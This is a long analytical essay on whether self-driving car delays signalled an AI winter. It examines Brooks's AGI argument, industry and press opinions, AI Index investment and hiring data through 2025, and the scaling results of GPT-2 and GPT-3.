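Brooks began *AGI Has Been Delayed* with Musk's promise of a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. He correctly predicted that there would be none on 31 December 2020. He counted only cars without a safety driver that took paying members of the public where they wanted to go on ordinary streets. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, said he would eat the million cars if they appeared.

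Brooks then turned to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he meant AI with human-level abilities. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AGI could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. A car can drive itself without having general intelligence.
3. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, expected driverless cars to take another 30 to 50 years.
4. Therefore, AGI is at least 30 to 50 years away, and perhaps much further.

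Under the first premise, AGI cannot arrive before a machine that can drive wherever a person can. The second premise is Brooks's reason for expecting AGI to arrive much later than that. Counted from 2019, Urmson's estimate puts the driving machine between 2049 and 2069. Brooks compared these dates with several forecasts of human-level AI.

| Forecast | Expected date | Compared with 2049 to 2069 |
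|---|---|---|
| 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference on human-level AI | 2023 to 2028 | Much earlier |
| The futurist Ray Kurzweil | 2029 | Much earlier |
| A survey by the Future of Life Institute | About 2050 | At the early end |
| Average of 18 people in a book by Martin Ford | About 2099 | Later, so no conflict |

Brooks concluded that even the people in Ford's book were "on average wildly optimistic". This doesn't follow from his argument, because their average date is 30 years after the end of Urmson's range. He was relying on his belief that the rest of human intelligence would be much harder than driving, but he had no estimate of how much harder. Brooks was one of the 18 and had answered 2200. He later changed this to 2300, and told a commenter he had chosen 2300 to show how inane it was to predict such dates.

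Another commenter questioned the first premise, suggesting that driving is closer to a reflex than to reasoning and that an AGI might not be able to do it. Someone replied that a system that cannot do something people can learn is less general than a person and so is not AGI. That definition makes the premise true, but the conclusion then applies only to AI that can match people at everything.

### What Urmson meant by 30 to 50 years

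The third premise is the weakest. In The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?* in April 2019, Urmson had said he expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. In June he told Slate that the early deployments would be a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles. The extract in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* describes the 30 to 50 years as the time "until they're everywhere".

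A commenter on Brooks's blog collected several interviews of this kind, including one in which Urmson expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years. The commenter argued that Urmson's date for having the technology ready was not far from Musk's. Brooks answered that Urmson clearly thought Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. He wrote that any earlier services would run in limited areas, usually where a car could stop if it couldn't handle a situation. The commenter replied that Level 4 taxis would still be a huge milestone because they would change the lives of people in the cities that had them.

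The commenter's reading of Urmson was the better one. In his interview with The Verge, Urmson spoke of Levels 4 and 5 together and did not tie the 30 to 50 years to Level 5. The Economist, in an October 2019 article reprinted in the Minnesota Star Tribune, also took him to mean that the cars would appear gradually over that period. But Brooks was right that the launch of a taxi service confined to part of a city is not the date on which his argument depends.

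That date is when the first machine can drive anywhere a person can. Urmson's five-year estimate was for something easier, and his estimate of 30 to 50 years was for something that would happen later. Even if such a machine existed in 2035, carmakers could still need decades to build enough of them to replace ordinary cars. On Urmson's figures, the earliest possible date for AGI could be anywhere from about 2024 to 2069, and a bound of 2024 would rule out almost nothing.

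Driverless cars could also become common without driving as well as humans if cities modified their roads to speed up the cars' arrival, as Brooks expected. When commenters raised this, he told them it was irrelevant to his argument. It is irrelevant to whether an AGI must be able to drive, but it matters if the evidence for when AGI will arrive is a forecast of how many driverless cars will be on the road.

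Brooks gave Urmson's estimate extra weight because it came from an enthusiast with more than ten years in the field. But Urmson had once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would never need a licence. His change of view suggests that the problem had turned out to be hard, but it also shows that his forecasts could be wrong by decades.

Anyone who expected AGI by 2030 would also expect a machine that could drive by then, and so would reject Urmson's estimate. Brooks's argument shows that the two forecasts conflict, but not which one to give up. To show that, Brooks would have needed a reason to think that Urmson could foresee breakthroughs in AI research outside the car industry.

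### What the lower bound leaves open

Even if Brooks had the right date, his argument would apply only to AI that can do everything a person can. A program could translate, write software or prove theorems at an expert level without being able to drive. Brooks went further and concluded that nobody could yet say anything sensible about the promises or threats of AGI, because it would arrive in an unrecognisable world. But a system might be very useful or dangerous long before it matched people at every task.

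The argument is also irrelevant to the winter claim, because companies can earn money from AI without AGI. It doesn't support the stall claim either, because a field can advance quickly and still be far from its final goal. Brooks (2021) wrote that 2020 was "not actually a year of any surprises", although the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, both appeared that year.

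Trent Eady, one of Brooks's commenters, asked which parts of driving existing methods could not solve with more data and larger networks. He noted that experts disagreed and quoted two of them. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, believed that data from Tesla's half a million cars "should be enough to cover every possible case". François Chollet thought that no realistic amount of data could cover everything a car might meet.

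Brooks called it a fool's errand to speculate about which research projects would succeed, because it had taken 30 years to get from backpropagation to deep learning. The warning is sensible, but it also applies to pessimists, because if nobody can tell which line of research will work, it is hard to be confident that none will produce AGI within 30 years.

### Seltz-Axmacher on the cost of rare events

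Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, the co-founder of the truck company Starsky, sided with Chollet in his farewell essay of March 2020. He wrote that the industry's biggest problem was that "supervised machine learning doesn't live up to the hype". He called supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples paired with the right answers, a sophisticated pattern-matching tool.

*Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) quotes the central argument, made by the co-founder, Seltz-Axmacher. In 2015, he said, AI seemed to be improving as steadily as computer chips and had gone from recognising cats to more or less driving within a few years. Five years later, the industry's consensus was that self-driving cars were at least ten years away. Seltz-Axmacher blamed edge cases. As a model improves, the situations it still can't handle become rarer, so examples of them are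 harder to find. The data also have to be more accurate. He saw exponential increases in cost rather than in quality, and concluded that supervised learning "seems to follow an S-Curve".

The rarer a situation is, the more miles a fleet must drive to collect examples of it. Suppose a network needs 100 examples to learn how to handle a situation. If the situation comes up once every 10,000 miles, the fleet must drive a million miles, and if it comes up once every 10 million miles, the fleet must drive a billion. By Eady's estimate, Tesla's customers drove about 6 billion miles a year, 500 times as far as Waymo's cars. At those rates, Tesla could cover a billion miles in two months, while Waymo would need more than 80 years. Engineers would still have to find the useful moments and work out what the car should have done.

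Seltz-Axmacher conflated the claim that progress follows an S-curve with the claim that each improvement costs more than the last. An S-curve rises slowly, then steeply, and flattens as it nears a ceiling, but rising costs do not imply a ceiling. If every tenfold cut in errors costs ten times as much as the last, quality will keep improving as long as someone can pay, or as long as computing and data get cheaper fast enough. Wladawsky-Berger (2020), who blogs about innovation, described deep learning this way. A system trained on ten billion documents would do significantly better than one trained on a billion, at a much higher cost, and there was no known amount of data beyond which improvement stopped.

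Either pattern would explain why cars were late, because a car has to be reliable before it can carry anyone without a driver, but only a ceiling would support the claim of a stall. Seltz-Axmacher's evidence also covered only one kind of learning and came from an industry where mistakes can kill.

He knew that industry well, but he had probably not seen the top of the curve in his own trucks. Starsky had fitted three trucks with self-driving equipment and had once sent one down nine miles of Florida highway with nobody inside, according to Gizmodo Australia. The company had focused on safety engineering while competitors added features based on machine learning, such as changing lanes. In FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure*, he estimated that going from "sometimes working" to statistically reliable took 10 to 1,000 times more work, a range too wide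 to be more than an impression.

Seltz-Axmacher expected the technology to stop at about Level 3, where the car drives itself in some conditions but a person must take over when asked. He thought nobody should bet a business on AI that makes safe decisions on its own. He predicted that companies that did would lose momentum over the next two years, followed by a few years with almost no investment in self-driving vehicles. He hoped somebody would run another unmanned highway test in five years. He still believed driverless trucks were possible if companies focused on removing the driver in limited settings.

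His account of investors only partly supports this forecast. He told Automotive News that by early 2019 venture capitalists had noticed they were putting in a lot of money and getting nothing out. Starsky's own $20 million funding round fell apart that November. But he also complained that investors admired his rivals' AI features and ignored Starsky's work on safety. If so, some investors were still willing to pay for machine learning in 2019, and Starsky failed partly because it didn't offer them what they wanted.

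Brad Templeton, who had advised Starsky before it started, replied in Forbes. His blog post about the reply, *Starsky Robotics is very open about why their robotruck company died* (2020), lists the founder's explanations: deep learning had not met the hype, venture capitalists had their own preferences, trucking was a strange industry, and people did not value safety enough. Templeton treated whether anyone else would succeed soon as a separate question. He was right to do so, because only the explanation about deep learning concerns what the technology can do, and a better-funded company could survive the other problems.

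Another reply, Towards Data Science's *Machine learning works—it just doesn't look like cyborgs*, argued that machine learning could fall short of general intelligence without being all hype. Its author disclosed that he contributed to software for running machine-learning models, so he had an interest in the answer. But Seltz-Axmacher's experience with trucks was not evidence against the many uses of machine learning where an occasional mistake does little harm.

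### The Economist on cars and language

The Economist made the broadest case. In October 2019 it described self-driving cars as a flagship for the power of AI, and in June 2020 it published a seven-article Technology Quarterly on the limits of AI. In the opening article, *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, Cross wrote that researchers were starting to wonder whether the technology had hit a wall, and that self-driving cars had become more capable but were "perpetually on the cusp" of being safe enough for everyday streets.

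Cars were one example among several. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, yet there was still a worldwide shortage of them. An investor's survey of European AI startups found that 40% did not seem to use any AI. Companies were struggling to get data, pay for computing power and fit the new systems into their existing work. Cross acknowledged that these practical problems slow adoption without necessarily reducing what AI could eventually do.

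He thought the algorithms had a deeper problem. They recognised patterns well but struggled with reasoning, common sense and unexpected input. He wrote that without another breakthrough, this put fundamental limits on AI, and that self-driving cars "may never arrive at all". He expected the same problem to limit how useful chatbots and personal assistants could become, because their statistical methods produced "a shallow appearance of understanding, without the reality".

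Delays in self-driving cars are weak evidence about language systems, even if both share a flaw. A car that misjudges one situation in a thousand is too dangerous to use, but someone who gets a bad suggestion for an email can ignore it. Cross counted suggested email replies among AI's successes. He described what language systems lacked in 2020 but had no measure of how fast they were improving, and his prediction about their usefulness was wrong.

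Cross nevertheless thought a full winter unlikely, because billions of people already used AI every day on their phones and the internet. He wrote of an "autumnal breeze" instead. The closing article, The Economist's *Humans will add to AI's limitations* (2020), also judged another winter unlikely but expected people to slow progress further. As Wladawsky-Berger explained, AI's mixture of power and fragility might make people reluctant to trust it with important decisions, and they would then impose political and social limits on it. He compared the likely autumn to the information technology downturn after the dot-com bubble burst, which lasted a few years before the industry began advancing again.

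In *Despite Tech Challenges, AI Is Not Experiencing a "Winter" in 2020* (2020), Tech Brew agreed that progress might be slowing but pointed out that companies were still making deals. Its example was Volkswagen's investment in Argo AI, which Volkswagen had agreed to in July 2019, so the deal showed little about investors' mood a year later. A better argument was that the United States and China treated AI as a top national security priority, which gave them a reason to keep supporting it whatever happened to robotaxis.

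### "AI autumn" and the researchers' replies

The BBC's *Researchers* reported talk of an "AI autumn" in January 2020, before The Economist wrote of autumn. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield University, said he liked the term, and several others agreed. Verena Rieser, who studied conversational AI at Heriot-Watt University, described "a general feeling of plateau". Gary Marcus said there was a growing realisation that current techniques could go only so far. Edward Grefenstette, a researcher at Facebook, said that more data and computing power had brought impressive advances but would not suit every problem.

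These were the opinions of about a dozen people chosen by a journalist, so they show that some experts felt progress was slowing, but not how common that feeling was. They also had little to do with late cars. The BBC listed driving, along with Go and translation, among the complex tasks that machines had already mastered. The researchers in its article were mostly disappointed that AI remained narrow, with each system good at only a few tasks.

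Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research, disagreed, telling the BBC that "we're only just scratching the surface of what might be possible". He expected renewed efforts over the next decade to make AI more general, partly by building on methods that had already worked. Marcus thought the field needed "real innovation" to go further. Kavukcuoglu offered no measurements and worked for a company that depended on the optimistic view being right, but future systems could at least settle the disagreement.

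In October 2019, *AI Winter Sets In*, from deeplearning.ai, warned that driving software's difficulties with classifying images and making decisions "could become indictments of the entire field", and that poor earnings at large AI companies could turn the press against AI. The article still found "little sign of impending winter", partly because of AI's revenue and partly because researchers relied less than ever on governments and other institutions. But private investors can also withdraw, and DeepMind had cost its parent company $570 million by 2018.

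In a March 2020 conversation among seven researchers, published by AIhub (2020), Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University passed on an industry colleague's explanation of why cars were late. The colleague said that when Google applied deep learning to speech recognition, its engineers had 20 years of experience with speech and could put the new networks into software that already worked. A company that then turned to self-driving cars had no such experience or software, so useful results would take much longer. The colleague worried that companies might stop funding the work before those results arrived.

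If so, the delays reflected unfinished engineering more than a limit to deep learning. This can't be the whole explanation, since Urmson and other leading engineers had worked on driverless cars for a decade or more. But it explains how the same technique could succeed quickly in one product and slowly in another.

The group also noticed that people meant different things by "winter". Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt said it could refer to lower expectations, less funding or a lack of progress. Steve Hanson of Rutgers University thought it usually meant that funding had dried up everywhere. Michael Littman of Brown University had become less worried about one because so many people were using AI. Carles Sierra, a Spanish researcher, added that European politicians were preparing to regulate AI, which they would not do if they thought it irrelevant.

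Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol, who led the conversation, admitted that the group was probably biased. Hanson, who called himself an optimist, could still imagine a backlash if an overhyped product reached the market and failed dramatically. Herzberg's death had not driven investors away, but the Uber car that hit her was a test vehicle and not yet a product on the market.

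## Investment, hiring and research output, 2018–2020

Private investment in AI rose every year from 2018 to 2021, so the predicted collapse did not come in those years. Self-driving companies received about a tenth of the money, and without investment in them the 2020 total would have been about 11% lower. Some other figures fell, including US job advertisements for AI skills and the number of companies raising money for the first time. Total investment dropped by about a quarter in 2022. None of these declines was deep and long enough to count as a winter, but the evidence for one looked stronger in early 2021 than it does now.

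### Private investment

Most of the figures come from the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Its main series covers private investment, the money that venture capitalists and other private investors put into companies. The series excludes acquisitions, stock-market listings, and whatever Google or General Motors spends on its own research.

The AI Index's figures for past years change from one edition to the next because it buys its data from Quid, which keeps adding firms to its database, as Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) explains. The table therefore compares that edition with Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) and the most recent edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

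| Year | 2021 edition | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| 2018 | 36.6 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| 2019 | 38.7 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 2020 | 42.2 | 61.6 | 73.8 |
| 2021 | – | 125.4 | 145.4 |
| 2022 | – | 91.9 | 113.0 |
| 2023 | – | – | 104.3 |
| 2024 | – | – | 151.5 |
| 2025 | – | – | 344.7 |

Most of the apparent slowdown in investment growth in 2019 and 2020 came from deals that Quid had not yet counted when the 2021 edition was published. That edition shows growth falling from 59% in 2018 to 5.7% in 2019 and 9.3% in 2020, which a reader of Piekniewski could fairly have taken as a sign that investors were losing their enthusiasm. The 2026 edition shows growth of 35% in 2019 and 27% in 2020.

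In the 2021 edition's figures, total AI investment rose in 2020, but investment outside drug discovery fell by about a fifth, from about $36 billion to about $28 billion. Companies using AI to discover drugs raised $13.8 billion that year, more than 4.5 times as much as in 2019. In SIEPR's *Money pouring into AI-assisted drug discovery*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson attributed this increase partly to the pandemic.

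That fall probably disappears in the later data as well. The 2026 edition shows total investment rising by $15.6 billion in 2020, while the increase originally reported for drug discovery was only about $10.7 billion. Unless Quid's additions were mostly drug companies, investment in the rest of the field grew a little.

### The share that went to self-driving companies

Piekniewski based his theory of a winter on the belief that cars were the main focus of AI investment. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) partly supports him. Autonomous vehicles were the largest category, with $7.7 billion, or 9.9% of the total, followed by drugs and cancer therapy with 6.1% and facial recognition with 6.0%. The report's text describes this as one year's investment, but a note on the chart gives the period as January 2018 to October 2019, and the percentage is consistent only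 with the longer period.

Autonomous driving therefore received more investment than any other area of AI, but about 90% of the money went elsewhere. The table shows driving's share over time, calculated by dividing each driving figure by the total from the same edition.

| Period | Driving ($ billion) | All private AI investment ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to October 2019 | 7.7 | 77.8 | 9.9% |
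| 2020 | 4.5 | 42.2 | 10.7% |
| 2022 | 1.3 | 91.9 | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 7.9 | 344.7 | 2.3% |

Suppose all the driving money had vanished in 2020 and investors had not moved it to other uses of AI:

42.2 − 4.5 = 37.7

The remaining $37.7 billion is about 2% less than investors put into all of AI, including self-driving cars, in 2019, and more than they put in during 2018. For total investment to halve, they would have had to withdraw all their money from self-driving cars and 44% of their money from everything else. For a winter to spread from cars to the rest of AI, people who funded drug discovery or fraud detection would have needed a reason to leave too.

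The Index may undercount investment in self-driving cars. Cruise alone had raised $7.25 billion by July 2019, nearly as much as the Index's total for the whole category over 22 months. One possible explanation is that Quid leaves out money from a parent company, or money that an investor has promised but not yet paid. If the true self-driving figure for 2018 and 2019 was twice as high, and total AI investment rises by the same amount, the self-driving share becomes 18%. Losing that 18% would have hurt, but AI investment fell by more than that in 2022.

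Something close to this experiment happened in 2022, when driving companies raised $1.3 billion, about 70% less than in 2020, and total AI investment was about 50% higher than in 2020. The comparison is rough because the two editions sort companies into different categories, but investment in driving still fell sharply while total AI investment rose.

### Fewer new companies

Piekniewski expected seed financing to dry up long before anyone officially recognised a winter. The closest measure in the Index is the number of companies raising money for the first time each year, which fell for several years, much as he had predicted. The 2021 edition reported a sharp decline from its 2017 peak. The next edition counted 1,051 newly funded companies in 2019, 762 in 2020 and 746 in 2021, according to Tech Brew's *AI investment more than doubled to $93.5 billion in 2021* (2022).

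Very large deals became more common at the same time. VentureBeat's *Stanford report shows that ethics challenge continue to dog AI field* reported four investments of $500 million or more in 2020 and 15 in 2021. Money was going to mature companies while fewer new ones got started. This could mean that the industry was consolidating around its winners, but it could also mean that a boom was in its last stage.

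A year later, though, Stanford HAI put the number of newly funded companies in 2021 at 1,669, more than twice the first count. Small first investments in startups probably enter a database later than $500 million deals do, so counts for the newest years tend to be too low. Later editions presumably raised the counts for 2019 and 2020 too, so some of the decline may be real. But the original drop from 2019 to 2021 was 29%, and a revision of more than 100% is large enough to account for all of it. The latest count, for 2025, is 3,499.

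### Job advertisements and company plans

Demand for AI workers had been growing quickly. Job openings that listed deep learning as a skill rose 35-fold between 2015 and 2017, according to *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018). The share of US job advertisements that listed AI skills rose from 0.3% in 2012 to 0.8% in 2019.

US advertising for AI jobs fell in 2020 for the first time in six years. Employers posted 300,999 AI jobs, down from 325,724 in 2019. Stanford HAI's 2021 AI Index calls this a drop of 8.2%, but its figures work out to 7.6%. The pandemic reduced hiring of all kinds, but AI jobs also fell as a share of all advertisements, which an equal drop across all jobs would not explain. Stanford HAI suggested that the cause was either the pandemic or a maturing job market. The pandemic could have lowered the share if technology companies cut back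 more than employers such as hospitals and warehouses did.

Other evidence from the same year suggests that demand for AI workers held up. The United States was the only one of six countries where the share of AI job advertisements fell. LinkedIn, which tracks people with AI skills who start new jobs, found that AI hiring rose in all 14 countries it examined, including the United States. But relative to overall hiring, AI hiring in many countries seemed to peak around 2020, then fell and levelled off. By 2022 the average share of AI job advertisements across US industries was rising again, from 1.7% to 1.9% in a year, though these figures used a different counting method.

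Company executives also mentioned AI less often on calls with investors, 4,734 times in 2020, down 8.5% from 2019. Mentions of "big data", an earlier fashion, had fallen by 57% since 2017. A drop that large in mentions of AI would have been much better evidence for a winter.

In a 2020 survey of companies by the consultancy McKinsey, 27% of respondents said they had increased their investment in AI during the pandemic, and half said the pandemic had made no difference. Carmakers and other assembly companies were among the most likely to report an increase. This is some evidence against the idea that self-driving car delays would reduce enthusiasm for AI, since carmakers were among the companies closest to those delays. However, the responses covered every use of AI, and carmakers used it mostly in their factories.

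### Papers, conferences and public money

Research was growing fast when Piekniewski wrote his first post. Shoham and colleagues found that the number of papers on neural networks had grown by 37% a year between 2014 and 2017, compared with 3% between 2010 and 2014. The number of AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before journals review it, also increased through 2017. Computer vision, the branch most useful to self-driving cars, had been the largest category of these papers since 2014.

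Conference attendance, which shrank in the last winter, was also growing. In 2018, NeurIPS, the field's main conference, drew 4.8 times as many people as in 2012. Another machine-learning conference, ICML, had grown 6.8-fold, and ICLR, which specialises in deep learning, had grown 20-fold. Conferences on symbolic reasoning, the approach that Marcus wanted to combine with deep learning, had barely grown. Attendance in 2020 is a poor guide to interest because the pandemic moved conferences online, so people no longer had to travel to attend.

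These research figures end in 2017 or 2018, so they show how much momentum the field had but not what happened next. They also have little bearing on the claim that progress had stalled. Chollet had complained that progress was slow despite the many new researchers, and a rising number of papers is consistent with that.

Government funding cuts had helped cause earlier AI winters, but in this period governments were increasing their support. In September 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a plan to spend more than $2 billion on overcoming the limits of existing AI. Germany promised €3 billion for AI and France €1.5 billion. Stanford HAI's 2019 AI Index reported that the US government planned to spend almost $5 billion on AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, about $4 billion of it from the Defense Department. DARPA's plan suggests that doubts about deep learning could bring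 money into the field by leading funders to pay for research into alternatives.

### What counts as an AI company

All the investment totals depend on which companies Quid counts as AI companies, and its choices can be surprising. The largest private AI investment of 2022 was $2.5 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese electric car maker, which was nearly twice the total for the self-driving category that year. In 2020 Yuanfudao, a Chinese online education company, raised $2.2 billion. Without that deal, the 9.3% growth reported in the 2021 edition would have been under 4%.

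Other definitions produce very different totals. A study by PwC and CB Insights, cited in *AI Winter Sets In*, counted $9.3 billion in venture funding for AI startups in 2018, less than a quarter of the Index's latest figure. The numbers can be hard to reconcile even within one edition. The 2019 report gives $40.4 billion for 2018 and $37.4 billion for 2019 up to early November, but $55.7 billion for the twelve months to July 2019.

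The broadest investment total, which includes acquisitions, is a worse measure for this purpose. It rose by about 40% in 2020, largely because of deals such as Nvidia's purchase of the networking equipment maker Mellanox. An acquisition can also be a sign of trouble, as with Amazon's purchase of Zoox.

Estimates of AI investment in any year could therefore be off by a factor of several. The direction of change is more reliable, since the PwC and CB Insights count also rose in 2018, by more than 70%.

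### The delay between mood and money

Investors can lose confidence well before total investment falls. A venture fund that raised its money in 2018 may still be investing it in 2021, and a company may announce a deal months after agreeing to it. Rising investment in 2019 and 2020 therefore does not by itself rule out that investors had already lost confidence.

The figures for 2021 are harder to explain in this way, because investment roughly doubled that year, three years after Piekniewski's post. In September 2021 Michael Littman of Brown University said that the field had "dodged our first threat of an A.I. winter" (Vanian, 2021, *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter*). Vanian noted that businesses had kept investing even though self-driving cars were still being tested in only a few cities.

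### The fall of 2022

Littman spoke when private investment was near its peak. In 2022 it fell by 26.7%, the first drop in a decade, with steeper falls of 35.5% in the United States and 41.3% in China. Most categories received less. In the 2026 edition, the 2022 fall is 22%, and a further fall of 8% in 2023 leaves investment 28% below its peak.

The two-year fall in investment after 2021 is the closest thing to an AI winter in the data. But investment in 2023 was still 41% higher than in 2020, and in 2024 it passed the 2021 record. The share of US job advertisements asking for AI skills rose in 2022 while investment was falling, whereas investment and jobs declined together in the last AI winter.

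The fall in AI investment appeared to be part of a general decline, since investment in startups of every kind dropped in 2022. Ray Perrault, who helped direct the Index, said in IEEE Spectrum's *State of AI 2023* (2023) that the Index had not established whether AI startups lost more investment than others.

The slump might have lasted longer without generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Investors were already funding it in 2023, so investment in other kinds of AI probably fell more steeply than the total. By 2025 generative AI companies received $170.9 billion, about half of all private AI investment. A longer slump would have been closer to what the pessimists predicted, but it would still have begun four years after the Tempe crash and spread far beyond cars.

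## GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 against the claim that progress had stalled

Research results are better evidence than investment figures of whether deep learning had stalled, because investors can keep funding a technology that has stopped improving. In 2019 and 2020 OpenAI released two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and GPT-3 was much more capable simply because it was larger. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any rival. These results refuted the claim that progress had stalled, but they did not show that neural networks had become reliable in rare situations, which was the main technical worry about driverless cars.

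### GPT-2

A language model is a network that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. OpenAI announced one called GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes how it was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. To keep out junk, OpenAI used only pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. GPT-2 was a transformer, a design introduced in 2017, and had 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights.

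Predicting the next word well requires other skills. Some web pages give an English phrase and then its French translation, so a network that knows some French will predict those pages better. Radford and colleagues suspected that a large enough network would learn such tasks without anyone training it on them. To get a summary, for example, they gave GPT-2 a news article followed by "TL;DR", which usually introduces a summary on the internet.

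GPT-2's results were mixed. It set records on seven of eight standard text-prediction tests. It also scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). But its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and they mixed up details such as how many cars had crashed. It answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly in one test, while systems that could look things up answered 30% to 50%. Radford and colleagues wrote that for practical purposes its performance was "still far from use-able".

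GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose, but not reliably. On familiar topics such as Brexit, OpenAI got a reasonable sample about half the time. Some of the weaker samples described fires burning under water.

The GPT-2 result most relevant to the claim that progress had stalled was a comparison of four model sizes. The largest model answered about five times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest. It still had not learned all it could from its training text, so a bigger model had a good chance of doing better.

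### Why text escaped the shortage of labels

The shortage of data that Piekniewski pointed to in 2018 was a serious problem for image recognition because people had to label the pictures. Text needs no labels because the next word is already the right answer. Given the sentence "The cyclist steered around the trailer", a network can practise predicting "steered" from "The cyclist", then "around" from "The cyclist steered", and so on. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

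Piekniewski had wanted driving networks to predict their entire input, which gives a network much more to learn from each example. GPT-2 did something close to this with text. It read passages of up to 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and was trained to predict each token from the ones before it.

Text was also abundant. For GPT-3, OpenAI drew on an archive of web pages containing nearly a trillion words, enough to train its largest model without repeating a passage. The company still filtered out low-quality pages and chose to repeat some of the better sources, but that takes far less work than labelling every example by hand.

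### The scaling laws

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how much language models gained from size, data and computing power in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss on a word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct word, so a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and 20% gives 1.6.

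With enough data and training, the average loss followed a power law:

loss = (N₀ ÷ N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions, and N₀ is a constant of about 88 trillion. Each doubling of N lowers the loss by 5%. GPT-3 would have about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, or nearly seven doublings, which should lower the loss by about 30%. That would reduce a loss of 2.3 to 1.6, so a network that used to give the correct word a probability of 10% would now give it 20%.

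Loss followed similar laws for data (exponent 0.095) and computing power (exponent 0.050). The networks improved smoothly as long as model size and data grew together. Design details, such as whether a network was deep or wide, made little difference.

These laws imply steeply diminishing returns. Ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. In that sense Piekniewski was right, and so was Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, the trucking founder who saw costs rising exponentially. But Kaplan and colleagues found no ceiling, and some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They expected the curves to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and roughly estimated that this would happen at or before a trillion parameters.

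*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) offered no theory to explain its laws, and some of its numbers were later revised. It recommended using most of any extra computing power for larger networks and relatively little for more text. DeepMind's later "Chinchilla" law gave data a bigger share, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attempts to explain the difference.

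Piekniewski had meanwhile repeated his argument about image classifiers in *AI update, late 2019* (Piekniewski, 2019), which contrasts a roughly 10,000-fold increase in computing power since 2015 with ImageNet accuracy that "had barely moved". He conceded that ImageNet was probably not the best measure. Kaplan and colleagues used a better one, a language model's loss, which leaves a great deal of room between a poor model and a perfect one. By their law, a 10,000-fold increase in computing power would lower the loss by 37%.

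They also noted that the accuracy of EfficientNets, a family of image networks from 2019, seemed to follow an approximate power law with size. If so, image classifiers were still gaining from scale in 2019, but the gains were hard to see on a test where scores were already near the maximum.

But a lower loss does not necessarily make a model more useful. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether better prediction led to better performance on real language tasks. GPT-3 was the first large test of this.

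### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and nearly the same design as GPT-2, so it was close to a pure test of scale. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). By Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. This gives a total of about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, more than 700 times the computing power used to train Xception, the image network that Piekniewski had used in 2018 to argue that increasing scale was no longer worthwhile.

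As computing power increased another hundredfold, the loss kept falling almost exactly as the power law predicted. GPT-3 could also learn a task from its prompt. A user could type 10 to 100 worked examples followed by a new case, and GPT-3 would usually continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Earlier systems had typically needed thousands of labelled examples and separate training for each task.

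In one of the tests, LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which a reader can guess only by following the whole passage. Shortly before GPT-3, other researchers noted that doubling the size of a model had raised the record by only 1.5 percentage points. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Piekniewski had reasoned the same way about ImageNet. The table combines results from Radford and colleagues and Brown and colleagues.

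| Model | Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 117 million | 46.0% |
| GPT-2, second version | 345 million | 55.5% |
| GPT-2, third version | 762 million | 60.1% |
| GPT-2, full version | 1.5 billion | 63.2% |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | 17 billion | 68.0% |
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 175 billion | 76.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 175 billion | 86.4% |

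Part of the improvement came from the examples, which showed that the answer had to be exactly one word. With them, a version of GPT-3 with only 2.7 billion parameters beat Microsoft's much larger model. But the examples helped only the larger versions, and they lowered the smallest version's accuracy by almost 20 points.

GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test, more than a specially trained system that could search 21 million documents. It could add three-digit numbers, use an invented word after seeing one definition, and write short news articles that people had difficulty telling from ones written by humans. But it was little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

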